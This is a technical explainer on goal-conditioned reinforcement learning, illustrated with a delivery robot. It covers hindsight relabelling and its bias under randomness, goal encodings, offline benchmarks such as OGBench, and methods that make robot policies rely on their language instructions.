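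Jeen and colleagues distinguished two more failures by adding noise to the inputs of a simulated walker's networks. Noise in the inputs to B made the agent infer the wrong task from the labelled states. When the noise was in the inputs to F and the policy, the agent had the right task but misidentified its current state. Giving each network a memory of the last 32 observations and actions improved performance.

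### Where the goal has to enter

Many algorithms train two networks together. The **actor** is the policy, and the **critic** estimates the values that determine which actions the actor makes more likely. The designer can give the goal to either network, and the delivery robot illustrates each case. The addresses are equally likely, and the softmax slopes work as before, with the critic's values in place of the actual rewards.

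If only the critic receives the address, its values are correct for both addresses, but the actor still has a single parameter for each destination, and that parameter receives the average of the updates for the two addresses. These averages are the same as when neither the critic nor the actor receives the address, so the robot still learns to use the lobby. At best, giving the critic the address makes the training signal less noisy.

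If the actor receives the address but the critic does not, the critic can only learn the average reward of each destination, which from an even start is highest for the lobby. The actor's gradients then point slightly away from the flats and towards the lobby for both addresses. The policy therefore stays the same for both addresses, the critic's averages don't change, and the robot learns to use the lobby for every parcel even though the actor receives the address.

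Starting with a policy that is usually right by luck would not fix this. Suppose the actor never uses the lobby and happens to choose the right flat 80% of the time. A parcel that it takes to the west flat is now a west parcel 80% of the time, and the same holds for the other flat, so the critic values both at 0.8. Because that equals the policy's average, every slope is zero, and the robot stays at 0.8 with no signal to improve.

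Things are different when the actor learns from the returns it actually receives. Policy gradient methods often subtract a **baseline** from each return, usually an estimate of V(s), and use the difference to scale the update. The return already depends on the goal, so the baseline need not. For a given state and goal, a baseline b adds

b · Σ_a π(a|s,g) · ∇log π(a|s,g) = b · ∇ Σ_a π(a|s,g) = 0

to the expected update, because the probabilities always sum to 1. A goal-agnostic baseline therefore leaves the average update correct, but it can make single updates very noisy. Suppose every west parcel comes with a bonus of 10 wherever the robot leaves it. A baseline that cannot tell the addresses apart is then 5 too low on west parcels and 5 too high on east ones. From an even start, the slope for the west flat under the west address still averages 0.156 per west parcel. The standard deviation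 of a single estimate rises from 0.14 to 2.5, so the robot needs more than 300 times as many parcels to measure the slope equally well.

| Actor receives the address | Training signal | What the robot learns from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| No | Critic with the address | Lobby for every parcel |
| Yes | Action values from a critic without the address | Lobby for every parcel |
| Yes | Actual returns minus a baseline without the address | The right flat, with noisier updates |
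| Yes | Critic with the address | The right flat |

The baseline result holds only for complete returns. Many algorithms save time by taking the reward from a few real steps and adding the critic's estimate of everything after that. If the critic doesn't receive the goal, its estimate is an average over goals. In a task that rewards the agent only on arrival, the actor would then get the same signal for all goals at almost every step. The safe choice is to give the goal to both the actor and the critic. Algorithms such as Q-learning have no separate actor. Their policy takes the action with the highest Q(s,a,g), so giving the goal to the value function also gives it to the policy.

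### Choosing how to encode the goal

The policy and value networks need the goal encoded as numbers. Colas and colleagues group the common encodings by what the numbers describe. The choice of encoding affects how well an agent can handle a goal it hasn't encountered before.

| Encoding | Example | A goal that training never used |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Goal 3 of 8, as a list of zeros with a single 1 | Its input has no trained weights |
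| Target features | Coordinates of a place or a block | May work if it lies near trained targets |
| Image | A picture of the desired scene | May work, but the picture also fixes irrelevant details |
| Language | "Put the cylinder in the drawer" | May work if the words are familiar in other combinations |
| Weights | 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for quiet | May work if it lies between trained weights |

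An index is enough to distinguish two addresses, but it doesn't show how similar goals are. Colas and colleagues note that even a collection of separate policies counts as a goal-conditioned policy of this kind, with the index selecting which one to run. Language can express goals that no target state could, such as growing any blue object or opening one door after another, but it makes success harder to check. A distance threshold is enough when goals are coordinates, whereas the designer may have to train a classifier when they are sentences.

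The encoding must also give different codes to goals that require different behaviour. If a parcel's label gives the building but not the flat, the policy still has to choose between the flats and the lobby. The averaging argument applies as before to goals that share a code, with p(g|code) in place of p(g). A goal-conditioned policy can therefore still settle on a compromise if the encoding is too coarse.

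Goals should have similar codes only if their values are similar. Borsa and colleagues observe that using a neural network implicitly assumes that small changes to the task description make small changes to the values. This is reasonable for feature weights, since a small change in the weights can only change the return slightly. But it may be false for flat numbers, because flats 12 and 13 could be at opposite ends of the building. A network that received the raw number would need many examples to learn where nearby numbers have different values.

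### What a general goal-conditioned agent has to learn

An agent that can reach many goals must have learned something about how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this. The result applies to environments with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state and acts deterministically. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and then another at the very next step, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

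They call the agent competent up to depth n if, for every such goal, it succeeds with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the highest possible probability. The theorem states that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can estimate every transition probability P = p(s'|s,a) with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06 for goals of depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001.

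In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a door opens on 80% of attempts and the agent must try it ten times. It can turn left first to bet that the door will open at most k times, or turn right first to bet that it will open more than k times. An optimal agent takes the likelier bet. The chance of at most seven openings is 32% and the chance of at most eight is 62%, so the agent turns right for k = 7 and left for k = 8. An observer who sees only that switch can infer that the door opens on about 80% of attempts.

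The method depends on the policy receiving the goal, because a goal-agnostic policy makes the same choice for every bet and the switch never appears. The goals must also reach beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve with its first action, its policy places no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. The method can also estimate rare transitions poorly, because the error bound may be large compared with a small P.

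*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or cannot observe the full state. For agents that act at random in fully observed environments, the proof requires δ below 1/2 and gives a somewhat larger error, which still shrinks to zero as the goals get deeper. These agents therefore still have to learn their environment.

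The theorem establishes that the information can be recovered from the agent's choices. The agent need not plan or contain a separate module that predicts the next state. Few trained policies come close to the competence the theorem requires, although Richens and colleagues report recovering accurate models from agents that fell well short of it. A delivery robot that chooses between two flats can have a policy that is optimal for both addresses but contains almost no other information about the building.

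## Training across many goals with relabelled experience

A delivery robot that guesses between two flats will often be right, so it soon learns from its rewards which flat goes with which address. If there are thousands of possible destinations and a reward only on arrival, an untrained robot may never reach the right one. If it never does, every attempt earns the same reward, and training has nothing to reinforce even though the policy receives its goal as an input. The standard remedy is **relabelling**, which reuses recorded experience as if the agent had been given a different goal at the time.

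### When almost every attempt fails

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of n switches. Each action flips one switch, and the goal is a particular pattern of on and off. The agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until the switches match the goal. Each episode lasts n steps, with a random starting pattern and a random goal.

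With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, and one episode can visit at most 41 of them. An agent that acts at random would have less than a 4% chance of succeeding even once in a billion episodes. Until it succeeds, every episode returns −40, so no action looks better than any other and the policy gradient is zero. Rewarding the agent for visiting new patterns doesn't help, because there are far too many to visit.

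A designer could instead use a shaped reward, which gives partial credit for getting closer to the goal. Counting the switches that are already right works for switches, but a good measure of progress is harder to find for a robot arm.

### Hindsight experience replay

A failed episode still contains information about how to reach the states it did visit. Hindsight experience replay, or HER, uses it as follows:

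1. The agent draws a goal and runs an episode with that goal as an input, adding some randomness to its actions so that it explores.
2. It stores every step in a memory called the replay buffer, together with the goal and the reward.
3. It picks one or more substitute goals, usually states that the episode reached. It recomputes the reward of each step for the substitute and stores another copy of the step with the new goal and reward.
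4. It samples stored steps at random and uses them to update its goal-conditioned value function and policy.

Suppose three switches are all off (000) and the goal is 111. The agent flips the first switch, then the third, then the first again, and ends at 001, which becomes the substitute goal.

| Action | Change | Reward for the original goal, 111 | Reward for the substitute, 001 |
|---|---|---|---|
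| Flip first switch | 000 → 100 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip third switch | 100 → 101 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip first switch | 101 → 001 | −1 | 0 |

The original rewards are all the same, but the relabelled ones mark the last action as good in state 101 when the goal is 001. Later updates carry that value back to the earlier steps. The agent took a detour in this episode, since flipping only the third switch would have been enough, but it doesn't have to copy that route. Q-learning compares the values of actions, so the agent will prefer the direct route once it has tried it.

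Relabelling, like Kaelbling's all-goals updating, is possible because the environment responds the same way regardless of the goal. It also requires a reward function that works for any state and goal, and a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. The learning algorithm must be off-policy because the agent chose its actions while pursuing a different goal.

A Q-learning network alone solved the switch task for up to 13 switches. With HER, it solved the task for up to 50, which have so many possible patterns that training can include only a tiny fraction of them as goals.

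Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at the target. Without HER, their algorithm solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for exploring helped only slightly, and only with sliding. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly, though half of the lifting episodes in training began with the box already in the gripper.

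They compared four ways of choosing substitute goals:

| Strategy | Where the substitute goals come from |
|---|---|
| Final | The last state of the episode |
| Future | k random states from later in the same episode |
| Episode | k random states from anywhere in the same episode |
| Random | k random states from all of training so far |

All the relabelling strategies except "random" did well at pushing and lifting. "Future" did best overall, with k at 4 or 8, and was the only one to solve sliding almost perfectly. Performance got worse when k was raised above 8. At k = 8, only one stored copy in nine still has its original goal, and that share shrinks as k increases.

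"Hindsight Experience Replay" also reports that HER helped even when every episode had the same goal. Training on many goals was faster still, so the paper recommends it even when only one goal matters. The shaped rewards it tested, which were based on the distance to the target, failed on all three tasks with or without HER. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, because clumsy pushes reduced its reward.

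### Why relabelling needs the goal as an input

A relabelled step is correct only for its new goal, so the policy needs to know that goal. Suppose the delivery robot takes a parcel to the west flat when the address was east. Relabelling stores a second copy of the delivery with a west address and a reward of 1. A robot that receives the address correctly learns from this copy that west parcels belong at the west flat.

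A robot that doesn't receive the address learns only that the west flat earned 1. If the two addresses are equally likely, its original deliveries to the west flat average 0.5 and the relabelled copies all earn 1, so the combined average is 0.75. The same holds for the east flat. The lobby is nobody's address, so deliveries there have no substitute goal and still average 0.6. The robot therefore switches from the lobby to one of the flats, and its real average falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

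Relabelling in effect replaces the goal distribution with one that depends on what the robot did. A policy that cannot see its goal then earns reward for reaching whatever it happened to reach, so options that are acceptable for every goal lose their advantage.

### Hindsight policy gradients

HER relies on off-policy learning, but policy gradient methods normally learn only from actions the current policy chose for the current goal. *Hindsight Policy Gradients* (Rauber et al., 2017) adapts relabelling to these methods with **importance weights**, which correct for how likely each trajectory would have been under the relabelled goal.

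Suppose the agent collected a trajectory while pursuing goal g′ and we want to use it for goal g. The weight is the trajectory's probability under g divided by its probability under g′. The transition probabilities are the same for both goals and cancel, which leaves

weight = Π_k π(a_k|s_k,g) / π(a_k|s_k,g′)

For example, suppose the delivery robot takes 10% of west parcels to the east flat to explore, and takes 50% of east parcels there. When it relabels one of those misdirected west parcels as an east parcel, it gives the delivery a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, because it takes west parcels to the east flat only a fifth as often as east parcels.

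In a longer episode, each reward needs only the ratios for the actions that came before it. The gradient for all goals, from trajectories collected under g′, is then

∇J = E_{τ|g′} [ Σ_g p(g) Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t,g) Σ_{t′>t} w_{t′}(g) · r_g(s_{t′}) ]

where w_{t′}(g) is the product of the ratios up to step t′ − 1. The sum over goals looks expensive, but only goals that earned some reward in the episode contribute. If the reward comes only on arrival, those are the states the agent visited.

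This estimate is correct on average, but the weights can vary enormously. The weight for a sequence of 20 actions is about a million if each action is twice as likely under the new goal, and about a millionth if each is half as likely. Rauber and colleagues found that learning was unstable, so they divide each weight by the sum of the weights for the same goal and time step across the batch. This introduces some bias but reduces the variance. This version generally needed much less experience than ordinary policy gradients in sparse-reward tests that included flipping switches, moving through rooms and pushing an object with a robot arm.

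### When the outcome was luck

HER has no such weights, and it can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building with ten flats, each equally likely to be the destination, and a chute drops each parcel at a random flat. Using the chute earns a reward of 1 if the parcel lands at the right flat, so its true expected value is 0.1. Carrying the parcel to the right door takes longer and is worth 0.5 after discounting.

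Suppose the robot tries the chute equally often for every address and also stores one relabelled copy of each delivery, with the flat where the parcel landed as its goal. Half of the chute deliveries stored for flat 3 were originally meant for flat 3, and their average reward is 0.1. The other half are relabelled copies, which all earn 1. The overall average is 0.55, so the robot learns to prefer the chute. With four relabelled copies of each delivery, the chute's apparent value rises to 0.82.

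The error arises because HER chooses the goal based on the outcome. An action's value should be an average over everything that could follow it, but the steps stored with flat 3 as the goal include too many where the parcel landed there by chance.

Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*. They take any finite environment and add an action that sends the agent to a random state and leaves it stuck there. HER overestimates the value of that action for every goal, and in their experiments HER learned to choose the action every time.

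They also prove that HER has no such bias in deterministic environments where the agent can reach every goal from every state. There, the state and action determine the next state, so choosing the goal afterwards cannot favour a lucky result. This helps explain why HER works well in simulated robotics, which usually has little randomness.

For random environments, Blier and Ollivier propose an update with two parts. The first raises the value of the agent's current state for the goal that state satisfies, which guarantees a learning signal. The second updates the value for a goal drawn independently of what happened, which avoids favouring lucky outcomes. The method is unbiased but noisier than HER, and they tested it only in toy environments. Rauber and colleagues prove that the unnormalised version of hindsight policy gradients is unbiased, which contradicts Blier and Ollivier's statement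 that hindsight policy gradients have a similar bias to HER. The versions that Rauber and colleagues used in their experiments do have some bias.

### Imitating past successes

A simpler method skips value functions altogether. It records some behaviour, labels each action with an outcome that followed it, and trains a policy to imitate that action whenever the outcome is the goal. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, call this outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning. They show that even with unlimited data it learns

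π(a|s,g) ∝ β(a|s) · Q(s,a,g)

Here β(a|s) is how often action a appears in state s across the recordings for all goals, and Q(s,a,g) measures how likely the action is to lead to g. The Q factor favours useful actions, which improves the policy. But β is an average over goals, so an action that is common because it suits one goal also becomes more likely for the others.

Suppose the delivery robot has two chutes. The left one drops a parcel at the west flat 70% of the time and at the east flat 30% of the time. The right one drops it at the east flat 40% of the time and otherwise in the basement. The best policy uses the left chute for west parcels and the right one for east parcels. Suppose this policy handles equal numbers of west and east parcels, each parcel is relabelled with the place where it landed, and a new policy is trained to imitate the chute choices under the new labels. The left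 chute delivered 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of all parcels to the east flat, and the right chute delivered 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The new policy therefore sends only 20/35, or 57%, of east parcels down the right chute.

Repeating the process makes matters worse, because the left chute becomes more common in the recordings each time:

| Round | East parcels sent down the right chute | East parcels that arrive |
|---|---|---|
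| Start | 100% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 57% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 35% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 22% | 32.2% |
| Limit | 0% | 30.0% |

The robot receives the address throughout and starts with the best possible policy, yet it ends up using the same chute for every parcel because the training data reintroduces the averaging over goals.

Eysenbach and colleagues correct this by training a second clone, π_N(a|s), that doesn't receive the goal. It learns the average β, so dividing by it removes the average and leaves only the useful factor. The new policy is

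π_new(a|s,g) ∝ β(a|s,g) · π(a|s,g) / π_N(a|s)

where β(a|s,g) is the previous policy for that goal. In the example, the best policy now stays as it is. A robot that starts by choosing evenly sends 57% of east parcels down the right chute after one round, 64% after two and 70% after three, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. The general proof of convergence also requires discarding relabelled trajectories that would have been much more or less likely under the new goal, but the experiments left out that step.

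The effect of the correction depends on the data. On an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement was 3%. The median improvement was 149% when the researchers skewed the tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, and 62% when they skewed the goals. Averaging does no harm if different goals take the agent through different states or require similar actions. A designer with only one goal can also avoid the problem by always setting that goal when collecting new data.

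### How far current methods can reach

Much recent work trains goal-conditioned policies offline, from a fixed set of recordings with no new attempts. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, with 8 types of simulated environment, 85 datasets and 6 reference methods. Each goal is a full state to reach, and a method's score is its average success rate over five start-goal pairs per task. Some tasks require **stitching**, or joining parts of different recordings. For example, an agent might have to move two cubes when each recording shows only one being moved. Other tasks involve random outcomes, image inputs, or routes of up to about 3,000 steps.

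Long tasks have been especially difficult. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps for each of four hard OGBench tasks. They had removed other difficulties, such as interpreting images and reaching goals unlike those in the data, but no method solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Increasing one method's networks to 591 million parameters didn't fix this.

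They attribute the failures mainly to accumulated errors. When a value function learns from its own estimates, an error near the goal passes back through every earlier step. In a test that required a long sequence of correct actions, performance held up better as the sequence grew when the agent learned from 64 real steps at a time instead of one.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, reduce the number of times an estimate depends on another estimate. Their method, DCRL, splits a recorded route at its midpoint, splits each half again, and continues down to single steps. It then learns the values of the short pieces first and multiplies them to get the longer ones:

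V(s,g) = V(s,w) · V(w,g)

where w is the midpoint. This works because a goal k steps away has a value of γ^k, so adding distances means multiplying values. A route of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds of combining, compared with about a thousand updates in sequence for one-step learning. A second update, with relabelled goals from the whole dataset, finds shorter routes by connecting different recordings.

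The table compares success rates on five of OGBench's hardest tasks. Multi-step learning uses several real steps before relying on an estimate. SHARSA, from the study of long horizons, also picks subgoals. Transitive RL splits routes at random points and learns the pieces in no particular order.

| Task | Multi-step learning | SHARSA | Transitive RL | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking a humanoid through a giant maze | 78% | 42% | 79% | 93% |
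| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 92% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 53% | 55% | 51% | 87% |
| Rearranging four cubes | 21% | 74% | 0% | 37% |
| Rearranging eight cubes | 0% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Average | 49% | 55% | 45% | 64% |

DCRL's success in the maze fell from 93% to 18% when Jeon and Lee made it learn the long pieces before the short ones. Task length cannot be the only difficulty, because SHARSA does much better than DCRL on the cube tasks, which take fewer steps than the maze. DCRL also assumes a deterministic environment. Its formula fails when outcomes are random, because the average of a product then generally differs from the product of the averages.

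*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports gains on some of OGBench's other tasks with a method called BGP. BGP succeeded in 60% of trials on a task that involves manipulating several household objects, compared with 51% for the best of four earlier methods. It also outperformed those methods on five humanoid maze datasets, with the largest gains in the giant mazes. Jeon and Lee did not include BGP in their comparison, so we can't tell from these results which of the new methods is better.

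### Deeper networks and more goals per step

Larger networks have helped more when the agent collects its own data. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the critic learns to distinguish states that came later in the same episode from states in other episodes. Every episode supplies its own goals, so the method includes a form of relabelling.

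Increasing network depth from the usual 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by 2 to 5 times in robot manipulation and more than 50 times in some humanoid tasks. Performance often improved in jumps as depth increased. On one task, a humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 layers walked there. Methods that combine HER with ordinary value learning stopped improving at 4 layers.

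Part of the benefit came from better exploration. Deep and shallow networks learned about equally badly from data collected by a shallow network, but when a deep network collected the data, a second deep network learned much more from it than a shallow one did. This suggests depth should also help when training on good recorded data, but Wang and colleagues found little evidence of that on OGBench and don't explain why.

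In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) return to Kaelbling's idea of updating every goal from every step. Relabelling each step with every goal takes one pass through the network per goal. Their method, LEO, uses a network that takes only the state and outputs the values for all goals at once. With 512 goals, it ran 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, and 264 times faster than that relabelling. Since LEO doesn't select goals by what happened, it also avoids HER's bias towards lucky outcomes.

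The tests of LEO used Craftax, a game that generates a new world for each episode, with goals such as making a stone pickaxe or standing next to a furnace. HER fits such goals poorly because it assumes that each state satisfies exactly one goal, and a state in Craftax can satisfy several. LEO had a higher average success rate than networks that receive the goal as an input with the full set of 512 goals, but not with a smaller set of 136.

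LEO did well on hard goals but sometimes did worse than the other networks on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues think this is because the network must produce outputs for every goal at once and cannot specialise in the current one. They therefore train LEO alongside an ordinary goal-conditioned network. LEO learns about goals the agent reached by accident, and the other network builds on what LEO has learned to develop more precise behaviour. This combination did well on both easy and hard goals.

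Relabelling is now also used to train robots that follow written instructions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a robot's failed attempts at a task it cannot yet do and relabels them with instructions for what they did accomplish. The aim is for progress on those easier tasks to carry over to the original one.

### Relabelling with other rewards

Relabelling also works when the goal is a set of reward weights rather than a place to reach. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) applies it to an agent with a single fixed objective. The method stores the parts of the reward separately, such as speed, posture and a penalty for effort, so it can later recompute any step's reward under different weights.

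The agent always explores with the original objective. During training, about half of its updates use the original reward and half use an altered one, for example with each weight multiplied by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. The policy and the critic receive the current weights as input. Because the choice of weights doesn't depend on what happened in the step, this method also avoids favouring lucky outcomes.

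On 23 simulated control tasks, this improved performance on the original objective by about 10% over SimbaV2, a strong existing algorithm. In another experiment, with a simulated dog, the altered rewards came from related tasks, such as standing and walking when the aim was to run. Adding these rewards to an agent that was already learning several tasks made it use experience 2.3 times as efficiently. Both gains came from the same recorded steps, without extra interaction with the environment.

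When Nauman and colleagues removed the goal input but kept the altered rewards, performance fell sharply, as the averaging argument predicts. How they encoded the weights made little difference. The size of the critic mattered more, since the altered rewards improved performance with 2.5 million parameters but not with 0.3 million.

Adding a reward tended to help more when it was less like the original, although the correlation was moderate and the effect of any one reward ranged from a 5% loss to a 10% gain. The trained policy could also pursue other objectives when given different weights. On three tasks, it averaged 0.58 on these alternatives, compared with 0.26 for an agent trained only on the original reward. It performed worse on objectives further from the original, because the agent had collected all its experience while pursuing the original.

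## Checking that the trained policy uses its goal

A delivery robot can receive the correct address with every parcel and still act as though it had none. In its training data, the surroundings may be enough to predict the address, so the robot never learns to use the one it is given. Training on one address may also undo what the robot learned for another, because the same network weights serve both.

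### When the scene predicts the instruction

Suppose the robot learns by imitating couriers in two buildings, each with a west and an east flat. It receives the address and a view of the lobby. The first building has a blue lobby and supplies 90% of the records. Every recorded parcel there went to the west flat. The second has a white lobby, and its recorded parcels were split evenly between the two flats.

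A robot that ignores the address can deliver 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of such parcels correctly by going west in the blue lobby and guessing in the white one. A robot that uses the address only in the white lobby delivers all of them correctly. But when the blue building receives its first parcel for the east flat, this robot will take it west. The records contain no such parcel, so the training error is the same whether or not the robot would deliver it correctly.

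The earlier inequality from Lian and colleagues also limits how much the training error can depend on whether the policy uses the instruction. The inequality follows from the definition of mutual information, which is how much the entropy (uncertainty) of the instruction ℓ drops when we see the action a as well as the scene v. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

I(ℓ;a|v) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|v,a) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

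The inequality holds because the entropy of an instruction is never negative. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it equals the reduction in uncertainty about the action from knowing the instruction:

I(ℓ;a|v) = H(a|v) − H(a|v,ℓ)

Behaviour cloning minimises the average of −log π. The lowest possible average is H(a|v,ℓ) if the policy uses the instruction ℓ, and H(a|v) if it doesn't. Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the lowest possible average by at most H(ℓ|v).

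In the example, the blue lobby leaves no uncertainty about the address and the white lobby leaves one bit, so H(ℓ|v) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits. The couriers always followed the address, so the lowest possible error is 0 bits when the robot is given the address and 0.1 bits when it isn't. If only 1% of the records came from the white lobby, the difference would shrink to 0.01 bits, and training would put very little pressure on the robot to use the address.

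Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, estimated H(ℓ|v) for two sets of robot recordings by training a classifier to predict the instruction from one camera frame. On ten tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the estimate was about two billionths, so one frame was almost always enough to identify the instruction. On their own recordings, with 75 instructions and randomly chosen target objects, it was 0.07, whereas guessing evenly among the instructions would give more than 4. But the frames came from random points in each recording, and once the arm is close to an object, the instruction can be inferred from the frame. The average therefore understates the ambiguity at the start, when the robot has to choose.

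### Rewarding actions that identify the instruction

Lian and colleagues, whose robot model did nearly as well without instructions on three of LIBERO's four suites, propose a training reward for actions that help to identify the instruction. By Bayes' rule,

log [ π(a|v,ℓ) / p(a|v) ] = log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v)

where p(a|v) is the probability of the action in that scene across all instructions. The right side measures how much more likely the instruction becomes once we see the action. In the white lobby, going west with a west parcel raises the probability of the west address from 0.5 to 1, which is worth one bit. In the blue lobby, the probability is already 1 and the action adds nothing. The reward can therefore strengthen the use of the instruction where the records are ambiguous, but it cannot make up for the missing east parcels.

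Their method, LangForce, relies on the order of the network's input, because the network processes each item using only that item and the ones before it. Lian and colleagues add 64 trainable tokens, and the part of the model that generates movements receives only the network's output at those tokens. That output can reflect only the image if the tokens come between the image and the instruction, but it can reflect both if the tokens come last. They train the network with both orders to predict the recorded actions. An extra training term favors token outputs that make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone. The finished robot uses only the order with the tokens last, so it runs no slower than before.

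On SimplerEnv, success rose with each part of the method:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 55.2% |
| With the added tokens | 57.5% |
| With both input orders but no extra term | 61.3% |
| Full method | 66.5% |

The type of language training matters. When Lian and colleagues trained the standard model to predict the instruction from the image, it reached only 56.9%. This task teaches the model to guess the instruction from the scene, which is the behaviour they wanted to remove. On a physical robot that had to pick up one of four vegetables, the full method succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the standard model in 71.

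It is less clear that the method works for the reason given. The tokens in the extra term come from the version that has seen only the image, so in principle they can't contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks. Lian and colleagues also report that LIBERO Goal's instructions are harder for their model to predict from the image, at 9.5 nats per token compared with 8.5 for the standard model (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They take this as a sign that their model has kept the right amount of uncertainty. But ten equally likely instructions carry only 2.3 nats in total, so both figures suggest that the models predict these instructions badly. The gains in success are better evidence than this measurement.

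### Learning the movements before the instructions

A network trained on images, instructions and actions together can predict most of the recorded actions from the images alone. Staged training teaches the model to do this first, without instructions, and adds the instructions in a second stage. In the two-lobby example, the robot would finish the first stage with an error of 0.1 bits, all of it from the white lobby, and could then reduce that error only by using the address.

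Xu and colleagues built a policy called BayesVLA in this way. They keep the first-stage network fixed during the second stage and train additional layers that take in the instruction. They also use different recordings for each stage, so that the second stage cannot simply reuse movements the network has memorised. In their simulated test, the robot must pick up one of four objects and put it in a container. The figures below are success rates. π0.5 is a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence.

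| Test | π0.5 | BayesVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 48% | 84% |
| New objects | 38% | 56% |
| New containers | 40% | 60% |
| New objects and surroundings | 32% | 46% |

Much of this lead comes from a ready-made model that proposes grasps. A variant with the same two stages but no grasping model scored slightly below π0.5.

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives a cleaner comparison. It first trains only the part of the model that generates movements, without instructions, and then trains the whole model with instructions. On the same four tests, the network scored 88%, 56%, 66% and 34% without the first stage, and 98%, 84%, 92% and 58% with it. The first stage also helped two other common robot designs in almost all tests.

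The next test compared APT with LangForce and π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO. One of its changes swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction the same, and another changes which object the instruction names. The figures are averages over LIBERO's four suites.

| Method | Objects change places | Instruction names another object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
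| LangForce | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| APT | 27% | 28% | 27% |

LangForce responded to new instructions far more often than π0.5 but coped worse when objects moved. The APT paper suggests that LangForce's training makes the policy depend too heavily on language and too little on what it sees, though the experiments don't test that explanation. APT did best overall but still failed in nearly three quarters of trials. The recordings seldom show the same scene with different instructions, and neither method removes this underlying difficulty.

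### Instructions that are hard to tell apart

A policy can also use its instructions but confuse them with one another. *DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small grid with ten possible destinations. Each instruction is a number, which a hidden random table assigns to one of the destinations. The number of instructions varied from 1 to 512, but the agent always trained on 1,024 random journeys. It did well with fewer than 16 instructions, but its success fell sharply as the number grew, and doubling the network's size didn't fix the problem.

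With 512 instructions, there are only two journeys for each. The encoding doesn't show that instructions 17 and 340 refer to the same place, so the agent cannot combine what it learned from them. The result is therefore partly due to a shortage of data, which the encoding makes worse.

DAIL addresses the confusion in two ways. First, it learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. If one task always gives a return of 0.5 and another gives 0 or 1 with equal odds, their averages are the same but their distributions are easy to tell apart. Second, it converts journeys and instructions into vectors, and trains each journey's vector to match that of its own instruction and differ from those of other instructions.

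Xie and colleagues tested DAIL in BabyAI, a grid world with about 6,000 tasks such as putting a grey box next to a blue key. The table shows success on tasks that were not in the training data. The starting point is CQL, a standard method for learning from recordings.

| Method | All unseen tasks | "Put next to" tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 72.6% | 27.6% |
| CQL with return distributions | 75.1% | 32.0% |
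| CQL with matched vectors | 77.3% | 39.3% |
| DAIL (both) | 81.7% | 49.1% |

The largest improvement was on tasks that name two objects, where instructions are easy to confuse. On instructions that people had written for a simulated household, DAIL succeeded in 57% of validation trials, compared with 52% for the next best method. It reached 92% on the training set, so new instructions were still harder for it to understand than those it had trained on.

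### When goals share weights

In the earlier example of a robot that receives the address, each address had its own parameters, so learning about one didn't change the robot's behaviour for the other. In a neural network, most weights affect behaviour for every goal.

Suppose a network has two shared weights. The score's gradient is (4, 0) for west parcels and (−2, 1) for east parcels, so increasing the first weight improves west deliveries but harms east ones. If both addresses are equally common, training follows the average gradient, (1, 0.5). For a small step, the effect on each goal is proportional to the dot product of its gradient with this update, which is 4 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = +4 for west and −2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5 for east. The average score rises, but the robot gets worse at delivering to the east flat.

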